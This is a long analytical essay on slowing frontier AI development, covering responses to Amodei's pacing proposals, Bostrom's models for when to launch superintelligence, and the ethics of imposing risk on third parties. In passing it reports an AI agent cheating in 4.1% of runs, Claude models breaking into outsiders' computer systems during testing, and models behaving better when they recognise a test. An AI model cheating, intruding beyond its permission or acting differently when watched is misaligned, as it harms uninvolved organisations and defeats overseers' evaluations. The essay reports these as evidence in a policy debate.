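Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, welcomed the November essay but thought it did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

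A 60- to 90-day waiting period would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it as progress accelerated. The six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the model's estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are middle estimates from very wide ranges.

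On these figures, a six-week delay by Anthropic gives the world a few days, so it should not count for much as a way of gaining time. But six weeks of better security could still prevent a theft, and better alignment training would improve the model itself.

Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time is needed. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The American lead over China is much shorter, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement, and would resume only if China was determined to race regardless.

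Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception. Outside evaluators with good access could settle the question, which is one advantage of Amodei's first step.

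The political scientist Dave Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be independent enough. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replies that bank supervisors are backed by law, whereas an evaluator who has no power over Anthropic and sits beside its much better-paid employees will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but says that the September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company was not worried enough to postpone its stock-market flotation.

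Karpf overstates when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In his June essay, Amodei had already called for government power to block releases, and in his September essay he asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators. But Karpf's worry about pay and independence would remain even if the law required companies to accept evaluators, unless it also determined who chose and paid them.

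### Should one company pause alone?

In the autumn of 2026, Scott Alexander criticised a view he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), which holds that a company that takes the dangers of AI seriously should stop building it even if its rivals carry on, and that its employees should resign. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the argument in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander would prefer a global pause but thinks it unlikely. He argues that without one, much of the remaining hope lies with careful companies that are still in the lead, so persuading them to drop out would be a mistake.

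Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on Anthropic's delay, illustrated this reasoning with hypothetical numbers. If things go well 80% of the time when a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, but only 60% of the time when a less careful one does, then a careful company that stops alone makes a good outcome less likely.

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the safety researcher Irving (2026) answers that this is true only of a company that stops for good. Irving proposes that a frontier company pause its capability research, invite others to do the same, and move its staff to alignment and product work. If the others don't pause, the company would resume training.

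Dearnaley's numbers can show how much this changes. Suppose a general pause would raise the chance of a good outcome from 80% to 95%, but would happen only if this company paused first. Suppose also that a company that pauses and then restarts loses some of its lead, which lowers the chance to 78%.

| What the company does if nobody follows | Chance of a good outcome in that case | Pausing is better if the chance that others follow is above |
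|---|---|---|
| Stays out of the race | 60% | 57% |
| Restarts | 78% | 12% |
| Restarts only half the time | 69% | 42% |

A company needs far less optimism about its rivals to justify a conditional pause than a permanent one. But Irving recognises that it would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really paused, which companies are not used to doing. The last row shows that pausing is much riskier if the company might misread that evidence and stay out of the race by mistake.

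Alexander's plan has a similar weakness. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes it as a plan for the careful companies to race ahead now, pause together just before AI becomes dangerous, use their lead to work on safety, and release an aligned system just before others catch up. Buterin objects that the plan looks the same as ordinary racing until the pause, and that everyone would be worse off if everyone reasoned this way.

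*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most careful companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to arrange one. The plan therefore depends on companies stopping when they have the most to gain by continuing. Anthropic's recent delays are some evidence that it would stop, but six weeks is a small sacrifice compared with what Alexander's plan would require.

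### Too little restraint or too much?

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks people worry far too much about regulating AI badly. Grace calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". In Grace's view, most bad regulation would merely slow AI down by accident, and a society that stopped developing something so valuable would be very unlikely to forget about it forever.

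The blogger wolajacy (2026) takes almost the opposite view in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that AI progress currently depends on extraordinary investment and that investors are easily frightened. A pause would probably end the boom, and AI would then advance only as fast as computer chips improved. The blogger considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

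Their main disagreement is about whether a pause is reversible. Over long periods, history supports Grace's view, since AI funding collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s and recovered both times. But each recovery took years. Someone who thinks mainly about humanity's long-term future can regard a ten-year delay as a small loss, but someone who is old or ill cannot. Bostrom tries to weigh these interests against each other in his model of when to build superintelligence.

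Grace's claim also seems too strong for rules that bind only some developers. A badly designed rule could slow careful companies but not careless ones, which would be worse than a simple delay. Grace's asymmetry is much more convincing for rules that slow everyone about equally.

### Why AI is harder to judge than a car or a drug

Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs to argue that all of them need outside testing. But a regulator trying to apply the break-even rule to an AI model would lack several things that car and drug regulators have.

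Regulators can compare driverless cars with human drivers, and drug trials have comparison groups, but the right baseline for an AI agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs is much less clear. A regulator might choose the previous model, a rival's model or a person doing the same job, and could reach a different verdict with each.

There is also no accepted standard for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. A drug company has to meet the FDA's standard of evidence, whereas AI companies largely set their own standards. Anthropic, for example, uses thresholds for how much a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, and its August risk report records changes to its thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research. The changes may be justified, but a drug company could not revise the FDA's standard between two products. When Anthropic's estimate of catastrophic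 risk rose from "very low" to "low", no outside rule determined whether "low" was good enough.

The product can also harm people who have never used it. Cars also injure pedestrians and cyclists, but a car can only hit someone nearby. The organisations whose systems Claude broke into had no part in the tests, and an agent with internet access could have reached many others. Buyers have little reason to pay for these people's safety, so competition for customers won't protect them.

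Three proposals before the US Congress would change who decides whether an AI model is released, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would change releases the most, because it would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, giving them a financial reason to protect people who are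 not their customers.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and at that rate it would release about seven more versions before then. Officials with the power to block a model would also have to decide how much risk is too much. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but expects disputes over its decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is still weak.

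## How much risk of catastrophe could earlier benefits justify?

A government can't use the break-even rule to decide how much risk of catastrophe is too much, because the rule does not cover a disaster that kills everyone.

Bostrom's February 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) tries to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the benefits of launching sooner. It considers only the interests of people alive today, and on that basis it often favours launching within a few years, even when the chance of extinction is high. Counting the interests of future generations as well would usually favour waiting much longer.

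### Surgery and the 97% limit

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the patient will die within months. The disease stands for ordinary human mortality. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. He prefers this analogy to Russian roulette, which some critics use.

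His first model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people have 40 years left to live on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's today, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

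This holds for any x below about 97%.

The limit is so high because the assumed gain in life expectancy is so large. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be one third. In a reply to readers, Bostrom said the figure of 1,400 years was "picked somewhat arbitrarily" to show that even a very risky launch could raise life expectancy.

The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death. One reader objected that superintelligence might let a few powerful people keep everyone else in servitude with no escape. If failure meant 1,400 years of a life as bad as ordinary life is good, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe would fall from 97% to 49%.

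### Waiting while people die

In the second model, developers can wait while safety research reduces the risk, but people go on dying in the meantime. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk of catastrophe. Rearranging Bostrom's formula for the best launch date gives a simple rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

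(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Suppose the risk is 50% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers it by five percentage points. About 2.5% of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so their deaths offset only about 1.25 points of the gain, and waiting is clearly worthwhile. After 9.4 years the risk is 18.6%, and the gain and loss from waiting another year are both about two points, so launching then is best under the model. By then about a fifth of the people alive today have died. Life expectancy, counting them, is still about 910 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

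The table gives some of the delays Bostrom calculated and corrects one misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the paper has 14.3 years, but a reader found that the formula gives 31.4.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 16.9 years |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
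| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because most of the danger is gone within a year or two, so further delay gains little. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because people die faster than the launch becomes safer. The longest delays come in between, when research is slow but still reduces the risk faster than people die of ordinary causes. If the risk is 99% and never falls, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

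These delays are probably too short, because the model overestimates how many people die during a brief wait. It gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites come to about 62 million a year. The actual number is lower because most people alive today are fairly young, so most of their deaths are decades away. With the actual death rate of about 0.8% a year, the rule is to launch when the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, that takes about 11 years instead of eight months. The wait should be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but still much closer to a decade than to eight months. The later models start from the same 1 in 40 death rate, although in some versions it rises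 or falls once AGI exists.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, someone with ten years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

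### Discounting and the quality of life

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. This lowers the limit in the first model from 97% to 44%. Although discounting favoured an early launch under the break-even rule, it usually favours waiting here, because the danger comes on launch day and most of the benefit comes centuries later.

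Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer, which is a reason to hurry. If it were twice as good, the discounted limit would rise from 44% to 72%. But the effect levels off. With the same discounting and a risk that falls by a tenth each year, launching immediately is never optimal in the model if the risk is above 34%, however good life would be afterward. When the difference in quality is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to launch earlier, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

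Bostrom also allows that extra years may matter less to someone who already expects many. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining life or end it. He bases the strength of this caution on health research into how people value longer lives.

The next table adds these changes one at a time, from left to right, using delays from Bostrom's tables.

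| Risk today and yearly fall | Basic model | With 3% discounting | With life twice as good | With extra years worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, falling 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | 1.1 years |
| 50%, falling 1% | No delay | 29.1 years | No delay | 4.4 years |
| 50%, falling 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
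| 80%, falling 1% | 14.3 years | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 31.7 years |

The best time to launch depends almost entirely on these choices when research reduces the risk slowly, but hardly at all when it reduces the risk quickly. For a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best decision could be to launch today or to wait 29 years, depending on these choices, and no experiment could settle which discount rate is right. Bostrom himself advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

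### Fast development and a short pause

Safety research might not progress at a steady rate. Researchers can study only weaker predecessors of AGI until it is built, when they can examine the real system and use it in their research. Bostrom expects this to produce a "safety windfall" that soon runs out. In one version of the model, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 5% before AGI exists, 70% for the first three and a half months afterwards, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% from then on.

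Bostrom advises building AGI quickly and then pausing before launching it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, if AGI is ten years away and launching it today would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe, the best pause after building it is 1.3 years, just long enough to collect the windfall. If people could also speed up the ten years before AGI, the best plan would be to skip them altogether and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

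On the model's assumptions, skipping those ten years of ordinary safety research would raise the risk of extinction at launch from 16% to 26%. Launching early is still better in the model because more than a fifth of people would otherwise die in those ten years. At the actual death rate, closer to a tenth would die, and people alive today would have roughly the same chance of surviving to see a successful launch whether or not it was delayed. The case for hurrying would then depend more on impatience for a better life than on saving lives.

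The model also assumes that an AGI does no harm before its developers launch it, so they could study it safely for as long as they liked. But Claude models broke into outsiders' computer systems during testing, and a far more capable system might do much worse before its planned release. Some current AI models also behave better when they recognise a test, which would shrink the windfall if researchers relied on such tests.

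In another version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is but can test it. Their best policy is to launch early if the tests go well and wait if they go badly, an example of option value. If AGI is five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if developers are willing to act on the results.

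He also lists ways a pause could backfire. People who pause too early may refuse to pause again when it matters more. Development may move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. A temporary ban could become permanent. He is most favourable to a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead by working on safety, because that pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. One reader replied that several of these dangers are examples of a failed pause, and that a successful one would also restrict chips and algorithms.

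### Who would get the extra years?

The models assume that a successful launch gives everyone a much longer life. A reader objected that the rich might keep life extension for themselves. Suppose a tenth of people would live 1,400 years and everyone else would still live 40. Average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk in the first model would be 77%. But nine people in ten would gain no years of life, so they should refuse any added risk of death, even though the gamble looks good on average.

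Other readers asked why only superintelligence could extend life. Ordinary medical research, helped by weaker AI, might slow ageing first. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer wait. He says that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to do 50 years of safety research before launching superintelligence, since most people could still expect to be alive.

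In one of Bostrom's scenarios with a 50% risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate drops to 1 in 1,400 before launch. His main tables don't account for such a breakthrough, and he never estimates how likely it is. Much less dramatic medical progress would also matter. If people could expect to live 100 more years without superintelligence, the best delay in the basic model for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year would be almost nine years instead of eight months.

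### Killing 97% so that 3% can live longer

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that a launch would kill. A reader pointed out that, under the first model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no better or worse than the certain death of 97% of people, if the survivors live 1,400 years in either case. Most people would be appalled by the second option. The reader argued that the first is even worse to anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3% who survive the second could rebuild civilisation.

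Bostrom replied that the first model only calculates when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" on that basis would be misleading. The later models include some of the factors the first leaves out. He added that deliberately killing a randomly chosen part of the population may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to progress is not, even if the expected deaths are equal. The bargain would also produce extremely unequal outcomes, whereas in extinction everyone would meet the same fate.

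These are good reasons to reject the bargain, but they don't make the gamble any better. The reader also pointed out that the problem doesn't depend on the 97% figure. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, launch in the basic model comes when the risk is still 32%. Someone who would refuse to sacrifice a third of humanity to benefit the rest should at least hesitate before accepting a one-in-three chance of losing everyone.

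The same reader suspected that the models might imply delaying forever. If the result today is a three-year wait, counting only the people alive at the time, it might be the same next year. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because safety research lowers the risk each year, which shortens the wait until the risk is low enough to launch under the model's rule.

### What people want besides more years

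In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom puts well-being before people's actual preferences. If asked what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, most people would probably find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. A defender of the model could say that such people misunderstand their own interests, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk of extinction on them for their own good.

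In the model, launching immediately at a 95% risk is the best choice only if safety research makes no progress and nobody discounts the future. Häggström's point is stronger at lower risks, where launching immediately is best under a much wider range of assumptions.

People want other things besides a long life, including good lives for their children. Bostrom argues that concern for the young is a reason to wait, but concern for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. This argument covers only love for people who are already alive, and Bostrom leaves the wish for humanity's survival to a possible later analysis.

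Some people also think that 70 good years are enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and says that it would justify a significantly later launch, because the young would have more to lose and everyone would have less to gain. He rejects it, arguing that extra years seem unappealing mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study suggests that old people value their remaining months highly, but it can't show how much anyone would value a 900th year, or what risk to everyone else they would accept to have it.

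Häggström accuses Bostrom of using a motte-and-bailey, a tactic in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that the world should hurry towards superintelligence, and the modest one is that hurrying follows from a particular moral view. Bostrom states several times that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he also offers a slogan for practical use and calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without conditions. A policymaker who read only the abstract and the conclusion could easily take the paper as advice to speed up. Häggström also complains that the paper does not mention consent, which a surgeon would need.

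### Future people

Bostrom told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered and would not defend it as correct. He thinks it may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, and that it is useful for philosophers to work out what each view implies.

*A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* explains why people have conflicting intuitions about whether preventing a happy life is a loss. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, no existing person is worse off, so the decision seems to wrong no one. But the child's life could have contained the same joy, love and achievement that make existing lives valuable. Extinction would prevent all such future lives, and a person-affecting view does not count their absence as a loss.

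Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) reached a very different conclusion from the later timing paper. It took an impersonal view, which also counts people who might live in the future. It found that even a very long delay in technological development can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential.

Suppose humanity could flourish for a million years after the safe arrival of superintelligence. Each year of delay would then lose about a millionth of that future. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would therefore justify waiting about 10,000 years, provided no other disaster struck first.

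Another disaster might well strike during the delay. A successful superintelligence might prevent a war or an engineered pandemic that would otherwise destroy humanity. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* argues that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other existential risks combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

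The launch rule can be adapted to this view. If all that matters is whether humanity survives, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces individual deaths in the calculation. Bostrom cites an earlier model of this kind. Suppose other causes have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, and safety research cuts the remaining risk from AI by a tenth each year. The best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to just under 1%. Starting from 20%, that takes 29 years, compared with eight months in the person-affecting model. If the yearly risk from other causes were 1%, the wait would be about eight years.

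Much of the case for a long delay therefore depends on how much weight future people deserve, though they don't need to count as much as the living. A reader of Bostrom's paper recalculated the basic model, assuming people would sacrifice a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. With a 20% risk falling by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. The risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%, and they could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case in the original table, this sacrifice added at least four years to the delay. People willing to give up half their life expectancy would wait at least 28 years.

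Bostrom argues that governments act more as if they were benefiting their current citizens than as if they valued all possible future people equally. They spend far more on present comforts than on preventing climate change, and they leave debts for their successors to pay. His critic agrees but replies that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction. The critic is right, and the recalculation shows how much even modest concern for future people changes the answer.

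### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, a planner decides how long to use an AI that mainly benefits people by speeding up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. As Bostrom summarises the results, the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If the AI also reduces death rates, the planner should accept a much higher total risk.

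A one-off gamble illustrates both results. Suppose people value a year of life at five times their yearly income, and an AI will either make everyone permanently richer or kill them all. The table gives the highest risk of extinction they should accept.

| Value of each further doubling of income | If income rises tenfold | If income rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the last | 32% | 58% |
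| Half as much as the last | 15% | 17% |
| A quarter as much as the last | 9% | 9% |

In the bottom two rows, greater wealth soon stops justifying more risk, because someone who already has most of what money can buy has little reason to risk their life for more. A longer life can still justify more risk, because it adds years in which to enjoy the wealth. If the AI also doubled life expectancy, the limit in the second row would rise from 15% to 58%. Bostrom's high limits also depend mostly on longer lives.

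*Life and Growth* (2016), an earlier paper by Jones, found that safety can be a luxury good. As societies become richer, an extra year of life gains value relative to extra consumption, so it can be best for them to slow growth or direct more research towards saving lives. By this reasoning, rich countries should accept less risk than poor ones for the same percentage increase in income.

### Paying for safety without a delay

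In all of these models, greater safety requires delay. Gan presented a model in November 2026 that tests whether this trade-off is necessary. It starts with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If developers shift some computing power from serving customers to safety research, and leave capability research untouched, the risk falls to 51% and capability arrives no later.

If this is right, it is a very good trade for people alive today. In Bostrom's basic model, with the risk falling by a tenth each year, getting the same improvement by waiting would take about 3.7 years. At 170,000 deaths a day, almost 230 million people would die in that time. The customers would lose some use of current AI, which is a much smaller sacrifice.

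The result holds only if extra computing power can speed up safety research. This is plausible if AI systems do much of the research, but less so if progress depends on human judgement or on experiments with systems that nobody has built yet. Developers must also be able to serve fewer customers without slowing their own capability research. That is doubtful over any long period, because sales help to pay for the next round of training, and a company that cut back on its own might lose customers to a less careful rival. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the risk of losing customers in this way.

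A 51% risk is still very high. Even under Bostrom's basic model, which counts only people alive today and probably overstates what they lose by waiting, it would be best at that level of risk to wait nearly ten more years if research kept reducing the risk by a tenth each year.

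## Who may accept a fault that others will bear?

A new technology can reduce the total amount of harm and still leave some people worse off. Suppose that in a region of a million people, 100 a year die on the roads, 80 of them in cars and 20 on foot. A fleet of driverless cars would cut total deaths to 50 but raise pedestrian deaths to 25.

The example is hypothetical, since Waymo reports far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

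Suppose also that everyone walks the same amount, but a tenth of people never travel by car. Engineers could eventually build a fairer fleet, which would be as safe for pedestrians as human drivers are now but slightly less safe for passengers than the first fleet.

| | Human drivers | First fleet | Fairer fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in cars | 80 | 25 | 32 |
| Pedestrian deaths | 20 | 25 | 20 |
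| Total deaths | 100 | 50 | 52 |
| Yearly risk to someone who travels by car, per million | 109 | 53 | 56 |
| Yearly risk to someone who never does, per million | 20 | 25 | 20 |

### Three verdicts on the same fleet

Utilitarians judge a choice by its total effect on everyone's well-being. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill quotes Jeremy Bentham's rule that everybody should count for one and nobody for more than one. On this view, regulators should admit the first fleet and prefer it even if the fairer one is ready, because the fairer one would lead to two more deaths a year.

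Contractualists ask whether each person could accept a policy. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), argues that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists compare people's objections one at a time instead of adding them up.

In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick proposed measuring a person's objection by the change in their risk. The first fleet adds five in a million to the yearly risk of a pedestrian who never travels by car, while keeping human drivers adds 56 in a million to the risk of someone who does. The traveller has the stronger objection, so a contractualist could allow the first fleet if the only alternative were human driving. But if the fairer fleet were also ready, choosing it would add only about three in a million to each traveller's risk, and the pedestrian's objection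 would be stronger.

If the fairer fleet is still some way off, the answer depends on the length of the delay (D years) and how long the fault would last (L years), as it does under the break-even rule. Launching the first fleet raises the pedestrian's risk by 5 × L in a million. Waiting raises the traveller's risk by 56 × D in a million, plus about 2.8 in a million for each year from D to L. The pedestrian has the stronger objection if L is more than 24 times D. A contractualist should therefore wait half a year for the fairer fleet if the fault would otherwise last more than 12 years.

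Some contractualists compare what people actually lose rather than the risks they faced. Someone dies under every policy here, so the strongest objections on each side are equal, and Scanlon allows the number of people affected to break such a tie. This version of contractualism would favour the first fleet.

Defenders of rights hold that some ways of treating people are wrong even when they reduce total harm. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do, not as a goal to promote. On this view, nobody may kill five pedestrians to save 55 passengers. But all driving puts pedestrians at risk, and Nozick recognised that banning every risky activity would forbid too much. He considered allowing some risky activities if the people who benefit compensate those they harm.

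A defender of rights would also care why the extra pedestrians die. If they die because they fail to hear a quiet car, their deaths are a side effect of a useful design. Pedestrians have a much stronger objection if the software steers towards them to protect its passenger.

*Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation by Britain's Department for Transport on ten draft safety principles, says that better road safety overall should not come at the expense of any group of road users. The draft principle itself is that cars should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group". A 25% rise in pedestrian deaths would probably violate it, though a manufacturer could argue that five deaths are proportionate to 55 lives saved.

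In the same document, the department declines to require cars to be safer than a "careful and competent" human driver, partly because a stricter standard would delay the benefits. So it accepts the argument from delay when setting how safe the cars must be overall, but not when deciding who bears the remaining risk. This seems sensible, because fewer total deaths do not by themselves compensate the people whose risk has gone up.

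### Consent to drugs, cars and AI models

A patient who takes a new drug usually bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, and right-to-try laws rely on this. Since 2018, US federal law has let people with life-threatening illnesses ask a company for an experimental drug without the FDA's permission, if they have run out of approved treatments and cannot join a trial. They must give written consent, and the company may refuse.

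Consent is a strong argument for letting a dying patient with no other options take an unproven drug. The patient loses little if the drug is useless, and an official who forbids it is protecting them from a risk they want to take. But patients need information to consent, and the law requires only that a drug has completed a phase 1 trial, which typically tests for safe doses in a few dozen people and reveals little about whether the drug works. Most drugs that complete phase 1 are never approved, and neither the patients who agree to try one nor their doctors know how likely it is to help.

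The patient is not always the one who suffers, either. Pregnant women chose to take thalidomide, and their children were born with the injuries.

Pedestrians do not choose the cars around them, and it would be impossible to ask each one for consent. Many might agree if asked. According to *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026), Hulse and colleagues found in 2018 that pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than drivers did. But a favourable survey result does not mean that those who disagree have consented.

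Legislation is the usual substitute for asking everyone who would bear the fault. Parliament passed Britain's Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the government then asked for evidence on the safety principles. It received 80 responses, according to the Department for Transport's summary, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Only 15 came from individuals and none from a disability group. Seven came from companies that develop or make the vehicles, and 11 from safety and road-user groups.

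The government also paid for workshops in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with separate sessions for drivers and non-drivers. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that the share of participants who thought "careful and competent" a reasonable standard rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Fewer than 100 people took part, so this is not public consent, but it suggests that people can reach a considered view on how much risk to accept if someone explains the choice to them.

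The public has had much less say over frontier AI models. Users can choose whether to use a model, but the organisations whose computers Claude broke into had made no such choice. Even a user's consent can be doubtful when the fault is sycophancy, because a flattering model may make people trust it more than they should.

### Is causing harm worse than allowing it?

The break-even rule treats a death in a driverless car crash and a death caused by waiting as equally bad. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. In *Killing and Letting Die* (1984), the philosopher Philippa Foot imagines rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. She says they may drive past another person who needs help but may not run over someone trapped on the road, even though one person dies and five live in either case.

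Responsibility is part of the reason. A company that releases a faulty car has chosen to do so, and others can demand that it explain the decision, pay compensation and fix the car. By contrast, someone who dies while regulators wait may have been killed by a drunk driver, who is responsible for the crash. If everyone were as responsible for the harm they fail to prevent as for the harm they do, nobody could meet their obligations.

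James Rachels argued against the distinction between causing a death and allowing one in *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975). In his example, one man drowns his young cousin for an inheritance. Another plans to do the same, but finds the child already drowning and watches him die. The second man seems just as bad as the first. The example shows that allowing a death can be as wrong as causing one, but it differs from the case of a regulator who delays a car, because both men want the child dead and the regulator wants nobody to die.

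However, a regulator that stops a willing company from selling a drug to a willing patient blocks a rescue that others were ready to attempt. Foot's rescuers would have a serious complaint against someone who closed the road. The distinction is therefore a better defence for a company that takes longer to finish its own product than for a government that forbids someone else's.

Someone can also think that causing harm is worse than allowing it and still accept the first fleet. If only the five extra pedestrian deaths count as harm caused, causing a death would have to be more than 11 times as bad as allowing one for them to outweigh the 55 lives saved. If all 50 deaths under the new fleet count, the threshold falls to two. For a car only 10% safer than human drivers, counted the same way, it is about 1.1. So even a mild preference for not causing deaths would rule out the barely safer cars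 that RAND's researchers wanted to allow, while leaving a strong case for much safer ones.

### The reversal test

People may also resist a new technology simply because they are used to the old one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) calls an irrational preference for things as they are "status quo bias" and describes an experiment on Californian electricity customers. One group had reliable power, the other had frequent cuts, and both could choose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of the first group and 58% of the second preferred what they already had. Fewer than 6% of either group chose what the other group had.

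Bostrom and Ord's test for status quo bias applies to anything that can vary by degrees. Someone who thinks that either increasing or decreasing it would be bad should explain why the present level is the best one. They devised the test for debates about enhancing human intelligence, but it works well on drug approval. An official who opposes both raising the Type I error rate from 2.5% to 5% and lowering it to 1% needs a reason for keeping it at 2.5%. A calculation for a particular disease could supply one, but it is harder to defend the same figure for both pancreatic and prostate cancer.

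Sometimes there are good reasons to leave things alone, such as the disruption of changing or the risk of a very bad outcome. The double reversal test is meant to account for these. Suppose a new kind of phone distracts drivers and raises yearly road deaths from 100 to 150, and driverless cars bring deaths back to 100. Years later the phones disappear, and deaths are about to fall to 50. Nobody would withdraw the cars to keep deaths at 100. Bostrom and Ord would conclude that the cars are probably worth introducing even if the phones never appear.

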